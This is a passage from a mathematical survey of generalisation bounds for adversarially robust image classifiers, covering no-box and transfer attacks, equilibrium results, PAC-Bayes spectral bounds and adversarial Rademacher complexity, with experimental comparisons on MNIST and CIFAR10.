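A small generalisation gap does not help if every model in the class performs badly on Q_H. Bose and colleagues define the F-entropy of an attack distribution as the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that any model in the class can achieve on it. The no-box attacker looks for the distribution with the highest F-entropy within the perturbation limit. Enlarging the class can lower this value but cannot raise it, because the learner has more models to choose from. However, a larger class can also raise the complexity term. The learner therefore faces the usual trade-off between fitting the training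 data and generalising from them, but with data chosen by the attacker.

For logistic regression, they find the best attack exactly when each feature can change by at most ε. Let w* be the weights that minimise the logistic loss under the worst perturbation. If none of these weights is zero, the attacker moves every input x with label y to

x − yε sign(w*)

This attack shifts all the inputs of one class by the same amount towards the other class, which reduces the margin of any linear classifier w by ε w·sign(w*) on every example. The reduction is largest when the weights of w have the same signs as those of w*, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's weights. A classifier with different signs loses less margin, but it will often do worse on the clean data. One fixed shift can therefore work against the whole class of linear classifiers, even though the attacker doesn't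 know the target's weights.

Bose and colleagues prove more generally that the game has an equilibrium, so it does not matter who moves first. The proof requires a convex class, such as all measurable functions or linear functions of fixed features. Networks with a fixed architecture do not form a convex class, and the paper leaves that case open.

### When the attacker learns the weights

In the earlier example, each of ten classifiers outputs a different one of ten features, and the attacker can reverse any one feature. An attacker who doesn't know which classifier the learner will choose can reverse a feature at random, which gives each classifier an error of 0.10. No fixed distribution can give all ten a higher error, because each attacked input fools only one classifier. With 10,000 examples from the random-reversal distribution Q_H, the learner can measure all ten error rates to within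 0.017 at 95% confidence.

If the attacker finds out that the learner chose classifier 9, they can raise the error from 0.10 to 1 by reversing feature 9 every time. The 0.10 was accurate, but it was measured under a different attack distribution. The attack distribution is now Q_f, which varies inside the supremum over f. The swapping argument therefore fails, and the learner has to move the attack into the loss.

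The learner can limit the damage by drawing one of the ten classifiers at random for each input. An attacker who knows the probabilities but not which classifier was drawn can again cause an error of only 0.10. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove a general version of this equality. If the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition, and the attacker can move each input by at most ε, then an attacker who chooses the most damaging distribution without seeing the classifier forces the same loss as one who responds to the learner's best random mixture. This result covers neural networks because mixtures of weight settings form a convex set even when the networks do not.

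The attacker may need to randomise too. In an example from Meunier and colleagues, two classifiers each have an adversarial risk of 1, but an even mixture of them has a risk of 3/4. If the attacker always moves points in one direction, the learner can reduce the risk to 1/2 by switching to the classifier that resists this. If the attacker instead chooses the direction for each point by tossing a coin, the risk stays at 3/4.

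Both equilibrium results determine the loss under a known data distribution, and neither contains a sample size. The learner still needs a bound such as the one above to estimate that loss from data.

### No-box attacks in practice

Bose and colleagues trained a network to generate attacks while a second network from the target's model class learned to resist them. In one experiment on CIFAR10, the attacker knew that the target was a ResNet-18 but had different training images from the target's. The generated attacks succeeded 87.0% of the time while changing each pixel by at most 1/32 of its range.

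In another experiment the attacker had the same training data but sometimes the wrong architecture. The table shows the targets' error rates.

| Network the attacker trained against | ResNet-18 targets | DenseNet-121 targets | Wide ResNet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 13.1% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.1% | 93.1% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.3% | 96.7% | 81.8% |
| VGG-16 | 96.1% | 94.1% | 85.2% |

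Knowing the exact architecture made little difference to these attacks. It mattered more for an older method that randomly resizes and pads the image while searching for a perturbation. That method caused a 90.2% error rate on ResNet-18 targets when the attacker also used a ResNet-18, but only 69.1% with a DenseNet-121 and 64.5% with a VGG-16. In model extraction, Cheng and colleagues found that copies were most accurate when they had the same architecture as the original. Keeping the architecture secret may therefore help against weaker attackers, but a defender should assume that Q_H works against a class much broader than one architecture.

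Adversarial training helped some networks more than others. Bose and colleagues' attack raised the error of four CIFAR10 networks trained with ensemble adversarial training from 12.8–21.5% to 41.4–52.2%. The error of a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

### The attacker's own generalisation problem

An attack tuned on a few surrogate models can overfit to them, much as a model can overfit to its training data. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem based on this analogy, treating the surrogate models as the training data and the adversarial input as what is fitted to them.

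Suppose that training a model amounts to drawing its weights θ from a distribution P. The attacker trains N surrogates and looks for an altered input x, within distance ε of a clean one, that causes a high average loss on them. Write z for the pair (x, y), and define

L_P(z) = E_θ ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

L_N(z) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θi(x), y)

The attacker wants an input with high L_P, because the target is a new draw from P, but can maximise only L_N. Let z be the allowed input that maximises L_N, and z* the one that maximises L_P. The transferability error of z is L_P(z*) − L_P(z). Since L_N(z) is at least L_N(z*), this error is at most twice the largest difference between L_P and L_N over all inputs.

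To bound that difference, Yao and colleagues define the model-ensemble Rademacher complexity:

Rad_N(Z) = E_σ sup_z (1/N) Σ σ_i ℓ(f_θi(x), y)

There is one random sign for each surrogate, and the supremum runs over inputs instead of functions. A high value means that the attacker can find inputs that fool almost any subset of the surrogates but not the rest. For linear surrogates with weight norm at most W and inputs of norm at most B, the value is at most BW/√N for losses that change no faster than the score. This is the earlier formula, with N now the number of surrogates instead of the number of examples. With B = 10 and W = 1, the attacker would need 10,000 surrogates to reduce the bound to 0.10.

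That figure is looser than necessary for an attack on one known image, because the supremum then covers only inputs within ε of the image, and the contribution of the image itself averages to zero over the signs. For linear surrogates, this replaces B with ε.

The theorem assumes that the surrogates and the target have the same distribution P. The surrogates may depend on one another, but any combination of them that can occur must also be possible under independent draws. For a loss between 0 and C, any α > 1 and γ = α/(α − 1), the transferability error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

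4 Rad_N(Z) + C sqrt((18γ/N) ln(2^(2+1/γ) H^(1/α)/δ))

The Hellinger integral H measures dependence. It is the average, under independent draws, of the αth power of the ratio of the actual probability density to the density under independence. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and is larger otherwise.

The proof idea is to first treat the surrogates as independent, so that the usual swapping argument gives the complexity term. Hölder's inequality then converts the result to dependent surrogates, since an event with probability q under independent draws has probability at most q^(1/γ) H^(1/α) under the actual ones. Yao and colleagues write the swapping step for the dependent surrogates, where it isn't valid in general. If all N surrogates are copies of one model, for example, swapping a single copy with a ghost model produces a combination that could never occur. Averaging over independent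 draws at that step repairs the proof and leaves the bound unchanged.

The bound is very loose for realistic numbers of surrogates. With independent surrogates, a loss between 0 and 1, 95% confidence and α = 2, the second term alone is 3.1 for 18 surrogates and falls below 1 only at 171. Even with the best choice of α, getting it below 1 requires 92 surrogates.

Dependence can make this far worse. Yao and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which some surrogates are fixed and the others vary freely. The dependence penalty vanishes as N grows if the number of fixed surrogates grows more slowly than N, but not if it stays a constant share of N. The penalty also contains the logarithm of the number of possible weight settings. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and one fixed surrogate, the second term would fall below 1 only with about 400 million surrogates in total. Yao and colleagues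 note that the true penalty may be smaller than this estimate.

A low transferability error means that the attack is nearly as good as the best one available. The attack may still fail, because even the best one may be weak if the models are robust.

### Experiments with surrogate models

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10, using six architectures, three levels of weight decay and three kinds of image transformation. They then used up to 18 of these networks at a time as surrogates to attack a ResNet-18. On all three datasets, using more surrogates made the attacks more successful, as the theorem would suggest. But ResNet-18 was not one of the surrogates' architectures, so the experiment does not obviously meet the theorem's assumption. An extension of the theorem treats the surrogates and the target as draws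 from a wider distribution, such as all models with low error, but 54 small networks are hardly a representative sample of that distribution.

The evidence on diversity is weaker. For squared loss, L_P is the loss of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions across models, so disagreement among the models adds to the attacker's score. In the experiments, the variance was only about a tenth of the loss, and about a hundredth in the CIFAR10 experiments that varied the number of surrogates. Most of the improvement therefore came from raising the loss of the average prediction.

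The bound also favours surrogates with small weights, but in practice the weights can be too small. When Yao and colleagues capped the weight norms at 0.1, the attacked models still averaged 92.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for a cap of 1 and 80.5% for a cap of 5. Surrogates with very small weights may be too simple to reveal good attacks, which the complexity term does not account for. On ImageNet, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned three surrogates with a loss that reduced their weight norms. The success rate of one attack on a ResNet-50 rose from 66.0% to 68.9%, although the new loss may have changed other things besides the norms.

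### When the target comes from a different distribution

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, allow the surrogates and the target to come from different distributions. An attacker might have only convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, for instance, while the target is a vision transformer. Their loss is high when the attack fails. In the simplest version of their theorem, the expected loss on the target is at most the sum of three terms:

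- the highest average loss on the surrogates when the attacked input moves by up to ρ
- the largest difference in expected loss between surrogates and targets, over all inputs that work well on the surrogates
- a sampling term that shrinks as the number of surrogates grows

The first term favours attacks that still work after a small change to the input. The second term is a discrepancy between models rather than data, and the attacker cannot estimate it without access to target models. The defender in the previous section faces the reverse of this problem.

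The sampling term comes from a PAC-Bayes bound and grows with the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR10 image. If ρ equals the limit on the change per pixel, the attacker needs more than 530 surrogates before the term falls below 1. Zheng and colleagues use the theorem mainly to guide attack design. They choose surrogates with different weaknesses and look for inputs that fool all of them even after small changes. Their attack transferred better than 23 earlier methods, which supports the design but doesn't test the size of the bound.

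## Attacks computed from the trained weights by a known algorithm

An attacker who has the trained weights may compute the attack by a rule the learner knows, such as FGSM. The learner can then include the attack in the loss and measure that loss on the training examples. The learner must still bound how much higher the loss can be on new examples, which is hard for deep networks mainly because the attack changes whenever the weights change.

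### Bounds for named gradient attacks

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, proved PAC-Bayes bounds for three attacks that measure perturbations by Euclidean length. The fast gradient method (FGM) is the Euclidean version of FGSM and moves the input a distance ε along the gradient of the loss. The projected gradient method (PGM) is the iterated version of FGM. Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM) maximises the loss minus a penalty (λ/2)‖δ‖² on the perturbation δ, with no fixed limit ε.

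Like the earlier bound for linear classifiers, these bounds count a training example as an error unless its margin exceeds a threshold, here γ. For a network with several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to random models, so Farnia and colleagues adapt a technique that Neyshabur and co-authors developed for networks without an attacker. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every trained weight. If, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no score by more than γ/4 on any input, a PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy networks also limits the error of the original network. If the distribution π fixed before training is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same standard deviation, the divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so a network that tolerates more noise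 has a smaller bound.

An attack complicates the noise condition because noise in the weights changes both the network's scores on a given input and the input the attack produces.

### How a small change in the weights moves the attack

FGM rescales the gradient to length ε, no matter how short the gradient is. If the gradient is very short, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its direction.

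Suppose an attacker can shift an input by u, where u is between −1 and 1, and the margin after the shift is 1 − wu + u³, where w is a weight. The slope of the margin at the clean input, u = 0, is −w, so FGM with ε = 1 moves to u = 1 if w is positive and to u = −1 if w is negative. Changing w from 0.01 to −0.01 therefore lowers the attacked margin by 2, from 1.99, where the attack fails, to −0.01, where it succeeds.

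Farnia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the gradient has length at least κ at every point within ε of the data, for every network in the class. A change of length v in the gradient then moves the attack by at most 2εv/κ. The resulting bound for FGM resembles the bound without an attacker, but its main term has an extra factor of

1 + (ε/κ) · Π_i ‖W_i‖₂ · Σ_i Π_{j≤i} ‖W_j‖₂

Here ‖W_i‖₂ is the spectral norm of layer i, the most that the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a network of five layers, each with spectral norm 1, the factor is 1 + 5ε/κ, and κ cannot exceed 1. At ε = 2.44, the value used in the CIFAR10 experiments, the factor is therefore at least 13, and it is about 1,200 for κ = 0.01.

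The constant for PGM contains a geometric series over the steps, because a change in one step alters the gradient at the next. The series stays bounded only if the gradient varies slowly compared with κ, and otherwise it grows exponentially with the number of steps. The constant for WRM does not contain κ, but it grows without limit as λ falls towards the bound on how fast the gradient can vary.

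The assumption about κ is hard to justify. Farnia and colleagues measured gradient lengths for one network on its training images and considered the results consistent with the assumption. But the theorem needs a minimum gradient length that holds over a whole region and class of networks, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss approaches zero as a network becomes confident of the right answer. The proofs also require smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU.

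The bounds led to a useful training method. Farnia and colleagues capped the spectral norm of every layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, while training it against PGM on CIFAR10. Accuracy on attacked test images rose from 50% to 62%, and accuracy on attacked training images fell from 99% to 92%, so the gap shrank from 49 to 30 percentage points. On validation images, the capped network reached 60%, compared with 55% for weight decay and 52% for dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting. These results support the idea that spectral norms matter for robust generalisation, but they do not test the constants in the bounds.

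Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, studied FGSM using Rademacher complexity. Their bound depends on the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices. Gao explains in *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models* that limiting both makes it possible to rewrite a deep network as a shallow one followed by a function of a few variables that is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes at a limited rate. The bound then doesn't depend on depth. Gao and Wang confirmed this in experiments on synthetic data, but the result applies only to networks with low-rank weights.

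### Removing the attack-specific constant

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed the constant by considering the worst perturbation instead of a particular algorithm's output. They define the robust margin of an example as the network's lowest margin within distance ε of the input.

The robust margin changes continuously with the weights, even though the worst input can jump. Suppose the margins of two networks differ by at most t at every input in the ball. At the first network's worst input, the second network's margin is at most t above the first network's robust margin. The second network's robust margin is its smallest margin in the ball, so it is also at most t above the first's. Swapping the networks gives the same bound in the other direction. The proof doesn't compare the two worst inputs, so it doesn't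 need κ.

In the example with the cubic margin, the worst input is u = −1 for both weights. The robust margin is 0.01 for w = 0.01 and −0.01 for w = −0.01, so it changes by only 0.02.

For a ReLU network with d layers, let U_i be the noise in layer i. If each U_i has a spectral norm of at most ‖W_i‖₂/d, and every clean input has norm at most B, the robust margin changes by at most

2e(B + ε) · Π_i ‖W_i‖₂ · Σ_i ‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂

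where e ≈ 2.718. Without an attacker the formula is the same with B in place of B + ε.

The rest of the proof follows Neyshabur and co-authors. It rescales the layers to have the same spectral norm, which is possible in a ReLU network without changing its output. If each layer has at most h units, then with probability at least one half, the noise in every layer has spectral norm at most σ sqrt(2h ln(4dh)). The proof then chooses the largest σ that keeps the change in the robust margin below γ/2 and substitutes it into the divergence. Since π must not depend on the trained weights, the proof repeats this for a grid of values of σ fixed in advance and adds up the failure probabilities.

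The result depends on the spectral complexity of the network:

Φ(f) = Π_i ‖W_i‖₂² · Σ_i (‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖₂²)

The Frobenius norm ‖W_i‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i. Each ratio in the sum lies between 1 and the rank of the layer's matrix. Write R_{γ,n}(f) for the share of training examples whose robust margin is at most γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network f in the class satisfies

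R_adv(f) ≤ R_{γ,n}(f) + O( sqrt( ((B + ε)² d² h ln(dh) Φ(f) + ln(dn/δ)) / (γ² n) ) )

If we hold depth, width and margin fixed and ignore the logarithms, the last term has order sqrt((B + ε)²Φ/n).

This bound has a strictly smaller complexity term than the one for FGM, but its training term counts errors under the worst perturbation, which are at least as frequent as errors under FGM. The complete bound can therefore be larger or smaller than the FGM bound, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as strictly smaller.

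Later work has reused the argument about robust margins. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, allow the noise in different weights to be correlated, and use their bound to derive a training penalty on these correlations. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the argument to networks that classify graphs, where the attack is the worst permitted change to each graph.

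### How much the attack size matters

In the experiments by Farnia and colleagues, ε = 2.44 was 5% of the average norm of a CIFAR10 input, so the average norm was about 48.8. If we take this average as B, then B + ε is about 51.2, and the attack increases the main term of the bound by 5%. In the earlier example with inputs of norm 10 and attacks of length up to 8.4, the increase is 84%.

The observed effect on CIFAR10 was much larger than 5%. AlexNet's generalisation gap was 21 percentage points after ordinary training and 49 after training against PGM. If the bound reflects what drives the gap, most of the difference must come from Φ and the margins, which change because adversarial training produces different weights.

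Xiao and colleagues tested this explanation by training VGG-19 networks with and without attacks. In the table, any bound of 1 or more is vacuous. CIFAR100 resembles CIFAR10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Gap, ordinary training | Bound | Gap, adversarial training | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 13,300 | 9.67% | 32,300 |
| CIFAR10 | 9.21% | 1.34 billion | 51.41% | 59.7 billion |
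| CIFAR100 | 23.61% | 341 billion | 78.82% | 16.6 trillion |

The bounds rise with the gaps, which fits the explanation, but the two don't rise in proportion. Adversarial training multiplied the gap by 8.6 and the bound by 2.4 on MNIST, and the gap by 3.3 and the bound by 49 on CIFAR100. Spectral complexity may therefore contribute to poor robust generalisation, but these figures don't show how much.

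The bounds are also far too large to certify anything. They shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so with the same weights and margins the CIFAR10 bound would fall below 1 only with about 10^26 examples. Much of their size comes from multiplying the layers' spectral norms. Doubling the norm of each of five layers, with the ratios in Φ unchanged, makes the main term 32 times as large. But even with all five norms equal to 1, a width of 512, ratios of 100, a margin of 10 and 50,000 CIFAR10 images, the main term is about 160 before the unspecified constant is included.

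### A known architecture and a known attack

Vicky Kouni's *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (September 2025) avoids the product of norms by using knowledge of the architecture as well as the attack. An unfolding network turns the steps of an iterative algorithm into layers. Kouni analyses ADMM-DAD, an unfolding network that reconstructs an image from fewer noisy linear measurements than there are pixels. Its L layers share one learned N × p matrix W, where p is the number of pixels. The attacker uses FGSM to perturb the measurements by at most ε in Euclidean norm.

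Kouni first bounds how fast the attacked output can change with W, including the movement of the attack itself. This rate grows at most exponentially with L and linearly with ε. The proof then covers the set of allowed matrices with small balls, so that every network in the class is close to one of finitely many. Rademacher complexity depends on the logarithm of the number of balls, which turns the exponential dependence on depth into a linear one. For n examples, the generalisation gap is roughly of order

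sqrt(N L log(1 + ε)/n)

This formula leaves out terms that do not depend on ε, so it does not imply that the gap is zero when there is no attack. By comparison, Kouni states that Gao and Wang's bound is of order ε times the product of the layers' norm limits, except when the weights have low rank.

The bound improves the dependence on depth but grows with the number of parameters. The full bound contains the factor sqrt(Np/n), where Np is the number of entries in W. The main experiments used greyscale CIFAR10 images with p = 1,024, N = 10,240 and n = 50,000, so this factor alone is about 14, while the measured gaps in mean squared error were around 0.0001. Kouni also needs a minimum gradient length κ, as Farnia and colleagues do.

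The experiments agree only partly with the predicted growth. When ε rises from 0.01 to 1, the short formula grows by a factor of 8.3. In a ten-layer network, the measured gap grew by a factor of 6.4 on CIFAR10 and about 27 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Faster growth does not contradict an upper bound, but it means the formula does not reliably predict the gap.

A larger N raises the bound, but in the experiments it lowered the test error, with and without an attack. The bound limits only the gap between training and test error, and a larger matrix can reduce both errors. At ε = 1 on CIFAR10, ADMM-DAD had a test error under attack of 0.034, compared with 0.229 for ISTA-net, an unfolding network with an orthogonal matrix. Kouni also tried ten-step PGD, which the theorem does not cover, and found that the gap grew in a similar way.

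### When the attacker uses a different algorithm

A real attacker can use a different algorithm from the one named in the theorem. The bounds by Farnia and colleagues, Gao and Wang, and Kouni limit the error only under the attacks they were derived for. Even an accurate bound of this kind would not have covered the slightly modified single-step attack that more than doubled the error of an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

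The smoothness assumptions made by Farnia and colleagues limit how much more other attacks can raise the loss than FGM does. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then no perturbation of length ε can raise the loss more than Kε² above the level that FGM reaches. For five layers with spectral norm 1, their formula gives K = 5. The limit is then 0.05 when ε = 0.1, but about 30 when ε = 2.44, which is too large to be useful.

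The bound by Xiao and colleagues still holds when the attack is computed from the trained weights, as long as the attacker stays within distance ε, because its loss already assumes the worst perturbation. They also extend it to any set of perturbed inputs with norm at most D, where D replaces B + ε. For example, rotating an image about its centre barely changes its norm, so for rotations D is close to B. The training term must then use the worst rotation of each training image.

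This protection makes the training term harder to compute. Running FGM or PGD on the training examples gives only a lower bound on R_{γ,n}, since a stronger search might find smaller margins. To get a valid upper bound on the adversarial risk, the learner must prove a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set of each training example it counts as correct.

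## The worst perturbation within a fixed distance: adversarial Rademacher complexity

Besides PAC-Bayes, one can bound the risk under the worst perturbation in a given set by bounding the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses. Both kinds of bound cover every attack that stays within the set and changes each example separately.

Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh introduced this approach in 2018, and Yin and colleagues did so independently in the same year. Write B(x) for the perturbation set around x. The adversarial Rademacher complexity of a hypothesis class is

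Rad_S(G) = E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σ σ_i max_{x′ in B(x_i)} ℓ(f(x′), y_i)

The supremum is large when some function in the class has a damaging input near the examples with a plus sign and none near those with a minus sign. Up to constants, the complexity gives the largest generalisation gap in the class, although the trained function may have a smaller one.

### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers we can find the worst perturbation exactly. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, so its margin is y w·x. The attacker may change each of the d features by at most ε, which is called an ℓ∞ attack. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ. This is a sum with one term per feature, so the attacker can choose each δ_j separately. The worst choice is −yε sign(w_j), which leaves a margin of

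y w·x − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

The loss falls as the margin rises. If it changes by at most one unit per unit of margin, Talagrand's contraction inequality implies that the losses are no more complex than the attacked margins. Let the class contain all weight vectors with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, where ‖w‖_p is the pth root of Σ|w_j|^p. Define u = (1/n) Σ σ_i y_i x_i and v = (1/n) Σ σ_i. The complexity of the attacked margins is then

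E_σ sup_w [w·u − εv‖w‖₁]

For an upper bound, we can take the supremum of each term separately. The first gives the ordinary complexity of the class, because a random sign stays random when we multiply it by a label. In the second, the best w is zero if v is positive. If v is negative, the best w has the largest possible ‖w‖₁, which is W d^(1−1/p) and occurs when all d weights have the same size. The average of |v| is at most 1/√n, and by symmetry the negative values of v contribute half of it. The attack therefore adds at most

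εW d^(1−1/p) / (2√n)

Yin and colleagues proved this without the factor of one half.

Their lower bound relies on symmetry. Reversing all the random signs turns u into −u and v into −v without changing the expectation. The class also contains −w whenever it contains w, so the complexity also equals E sup [w·u + εv‖w‖₁]. If we average the two expressions and combine the suprema, the terms with ε cancel and leave the ordinary complexity, so the adversarial complexity is never below the ordinary one. A similar average cancels w·u instead and shows that the adversarial complexity is at least 1/√2 times the term that the attack adds to the upper bound.

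The dependence on dimension comes from the largest possible ‖w‖₁. When p = 2, a classifier can spread its weight over all d features, so the attacker's d small changes can add up. When p = 1, the class limits ‖w‖₁ to W, so the factor d^(1−1/p) equals 1.

For MNIST-sized images with d = 784, ε = 0.1, n = 60,000, W = 1 and p = 2, εW√d/√n is 0.1 × 28/245, or about 0.011, and the factor of one half reduces it to 0.0057. If the inputs have norm at most 10, the ordinary complexity is at most 0.041. With a margin threshold of 1 and 95% confidence, the adversarial error rate is at most 0.11 above the share of training examples whose attacked margin is below the threshold, and the attack contributes only 0.011 of the 0.11.

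The attack can increase the training term much more. A classifier with Euclidean norm 1 and equal weights on all 784 pixels has ‖w‖₁ = 28, so the attack lowers each of its margins by 2.8. Many training examples that were above the threshold may fall below it.

With p = 1 and W = 1, the attack adds only 0.0002 to the complexity, but this class is much smaller. It would need W = 28 to include the classifier with equal weights, and the added term would then be 0.0057 again. A limit on ‖w‖₁ therefore helps only if a classifier that relies on relatively few pixels can do well.

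By contrast, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved in 2018 that an attack doesn't increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, so the earlier bound of 0.38 for 784 inputs and 60,000 examples still holds. Yin and colleagues object that this result doesn't explain why robust generalisation is hard in practice.

They tested their explanation by training linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs for each setting. A stronger penalty on ‖w‖₁ reduced the gap between training and test error under attack. The penalty also reduced the gap for a four-layer network trained against PGD.

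In another experiment, they varied the number of pixels while keeping each image's Euclidean norm fixed. The gap grew with the number of pixels, as expected from the bound. To get from 784 to 3,136 pixels, they replaced each pixel with four pixels of half its value but left ε unchanged. For a linear classifier with equal weights on those four pixels, this is the same as doubling ε on the original images. The experiment therefore confirms that the product ε√d matters, but it doesn't show that higher resolution is harmful when ε shrinks with the pixel values.

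### Other norms and one hidden layer

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the calculation to attacks with ‖δ‖_r ≤ ε for any r ≥ 1. The worst perturbation then lowers the margin by ε‖w‖_s, where 1/r + 1/s = 1, and the attack adds at most

εW max(d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1) / (2√n)

This improves the result for ℓ∞ attacks by the factor of one half. The dependence on dimension disappears when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, so a learner who expects Euclidean attacks can limit the Euclidean norm of the weights, and one who expects ℓ∞ attacks should limit ‖w‖₁. The two cases are consistent. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 2.8, and the formula for a Euclidean attack with ε = 2.8 again gives 0.0057.

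Awasthi and colleagues also bounded the complexity of networks with one hidden layer of h units. Let W limit the norm of each unit's incoming weights and Λ the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. For a Euclidean attack, p = 2 and ReLU units, the complexity is at most

WΛ(B + ε)/√n × (1 + sqrt(d(h + 1) ln 36))

where B is the largest norm of a clean input. The second factor exceeds 500 for 784 inputs and 100 hidden units. With W = Λ = 1, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and 60,000 examples, the bound is about 22, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

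A second bound for ReLU networks replaces this factor with quantities that depend on the data. At the worst input for each example, each hidden unit is active, inactive or exactly at the switching point. The bound depends on how many such patterns the sample can produce. Under further assumptions, that number is at most h raised to a power of order 1/ε². This limit does not depend on d, but the exponent is of order 100 when ε = 0.1.

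### Why depth makes the problem harder

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights and the label. In a ReLU network, units switch on and off as the input moves, so the most damaging direction can change within the perturbation set. Awasthi and colleagues note that even checking whether a given network is robust at a given input is NP-hard, which makes a simple formula for the worst input unlikely.

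The usual layer-by-layer calculation fails because the worst input can change with the last layer even when the first layer stays the same. Suppose the input is a single number x = 0.05 with label +1, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.1. The hidden layer computes max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). If the last layer subtracts the second from the first, the score is x and the worst input is −0.05. If it adds them, the score is |x| and the worst input is 0.

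### Bounds on a surrogate loss

Several early papers replaced the worst-case loss with a surrogate that contains no maximum. Khim and Loh's tree transformation takes the maximum separately inside the network, as if the attacker could perturb the input differently for different parts of the network. This surrogate is never below the true worst-case loss, but *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) points out that it can become exponentially looser with depth. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose solution also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

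Such a surrogate can certify a model. If its average on the training sample is R̂_n(f), the standard theorem gives

R_adv(f) ≤ R̂_n(f) + the complexity and confidence terms for the surrogate

This bound does not explain the generalisation gap, however. To bound the gap, we subtract the average worst-case loss on the training sample from both sides. The right-hand side then includes the difference between the surrogate and the true worst-case loss on that sample, which need not shrink as the sample grows. For example, a surrogate that always equals 1 is a valid upper bound on any loss between 0 and 1, and it has zero complexity and zero generalisation gap. The true gap could still be 0.49, as in the CIFAR10 network that Yin and colleagues cite.

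### Covering the networks

Later papers used covering arguments like Kouni's to bound the complexity of the true worst-case loss. These arguments approximate every function in the class by a member of a finite set called the cover. Dudley's integral, a standard result, converts the sizes of the covers needed at all levels of accuracy into a bound on Rademacher complexity. As before, the difficulty is that two similar networks may have very different worst inputs.

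Xiao and colleagues (2026) solve this with the argument used in the previous section to compare the robust margins of two networks. For any training example, the worst-case losses of two networks differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at a single input z, the worst input for the network with the higher worst-case loss. Xiao and colleagues call z an intermediate adversarial example.

Covering the weights is then enough. We place a fine grid over the allowed weight matrices of each layer and replace a network's layers one at a time with their nearest grid points. Each replacement changes the output by at most an amount that depends only on the grid spacing, the norms of the other layers and the length of the input. This bound holds for every input in the perturbation set, so it applies to z even though z depends on both networks.

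Let the network have L layers with N weights in total, and let M_j limit the Frobenius norm of layer j. For two classes, a Euclidean attack, and activation functions and a loss that change no faster than their inputs, the theorem states that the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most

24 (B + ε) · Π_j M_j · sqrt(N ln(3L)/n)

If no layer, including the input, is wider than h, the bound is of order (B + ε) h sqrt(L log L) Π_j M_j/√n. For an ℓ∞ attack, B + ε becomes √d times the sum of the largest pixel value and ε. With more than two classes and a margin threshold γ, the bound is larger by a factor of 2/γ.

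Covering every weight makes the bound loose. For a five-layer network with 1.3 million weights, trained on 50,000 examples, the bound is about 200 even if each M_j is 1 and no attacked input is longer than 1. The scores of such a network are at most 1 in absolute value, so the complexity of its margins is also at most 1.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε) Π_j M_j/√n for some activation function and some sample, so the product of norms is unavoidable in a bound this general. But their construction uses the identity as the activation function, which makes the network linear, and the lower bound applies to the whole class rather than to the networks that training produces.

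### Covering the perturbations instead

Mustafa and colleagues place the grid over the perturbations, choosing a finite set such that every allowed perturbation is close to one in the set. If the loss doesn't change too quickly with the perturbation, its maximum over the grid is close to its maximum over all allowed perturbations. Adding each grid perturbation to each training input gives a much larger sample that no longer depends on the network, so existing covering bounds for ordinary losses apply to it.

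A grid with ten values for each of 784 pixels contains 10^784 perturbations, but the complexity bound depends only on the square root of the logarithm of that number. This square root is about 42 here and grows as √d in general, where d is the number of pixels. The method is unnecessary for linear classifiers, because their worst perturbation is known exactly.

This approach also covers attacks other than adding noise. A rotation or shear of an image has only four adjustable numbers, so the same calculation gives about 3 instead of 42. Mustafa and colleagues also prove bounds that grow only logarithmically with the number of classes. If the loss is smooth and the worst-case training loss is zero, they obtain a gap of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

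### A bound that nearly matches ordinary training

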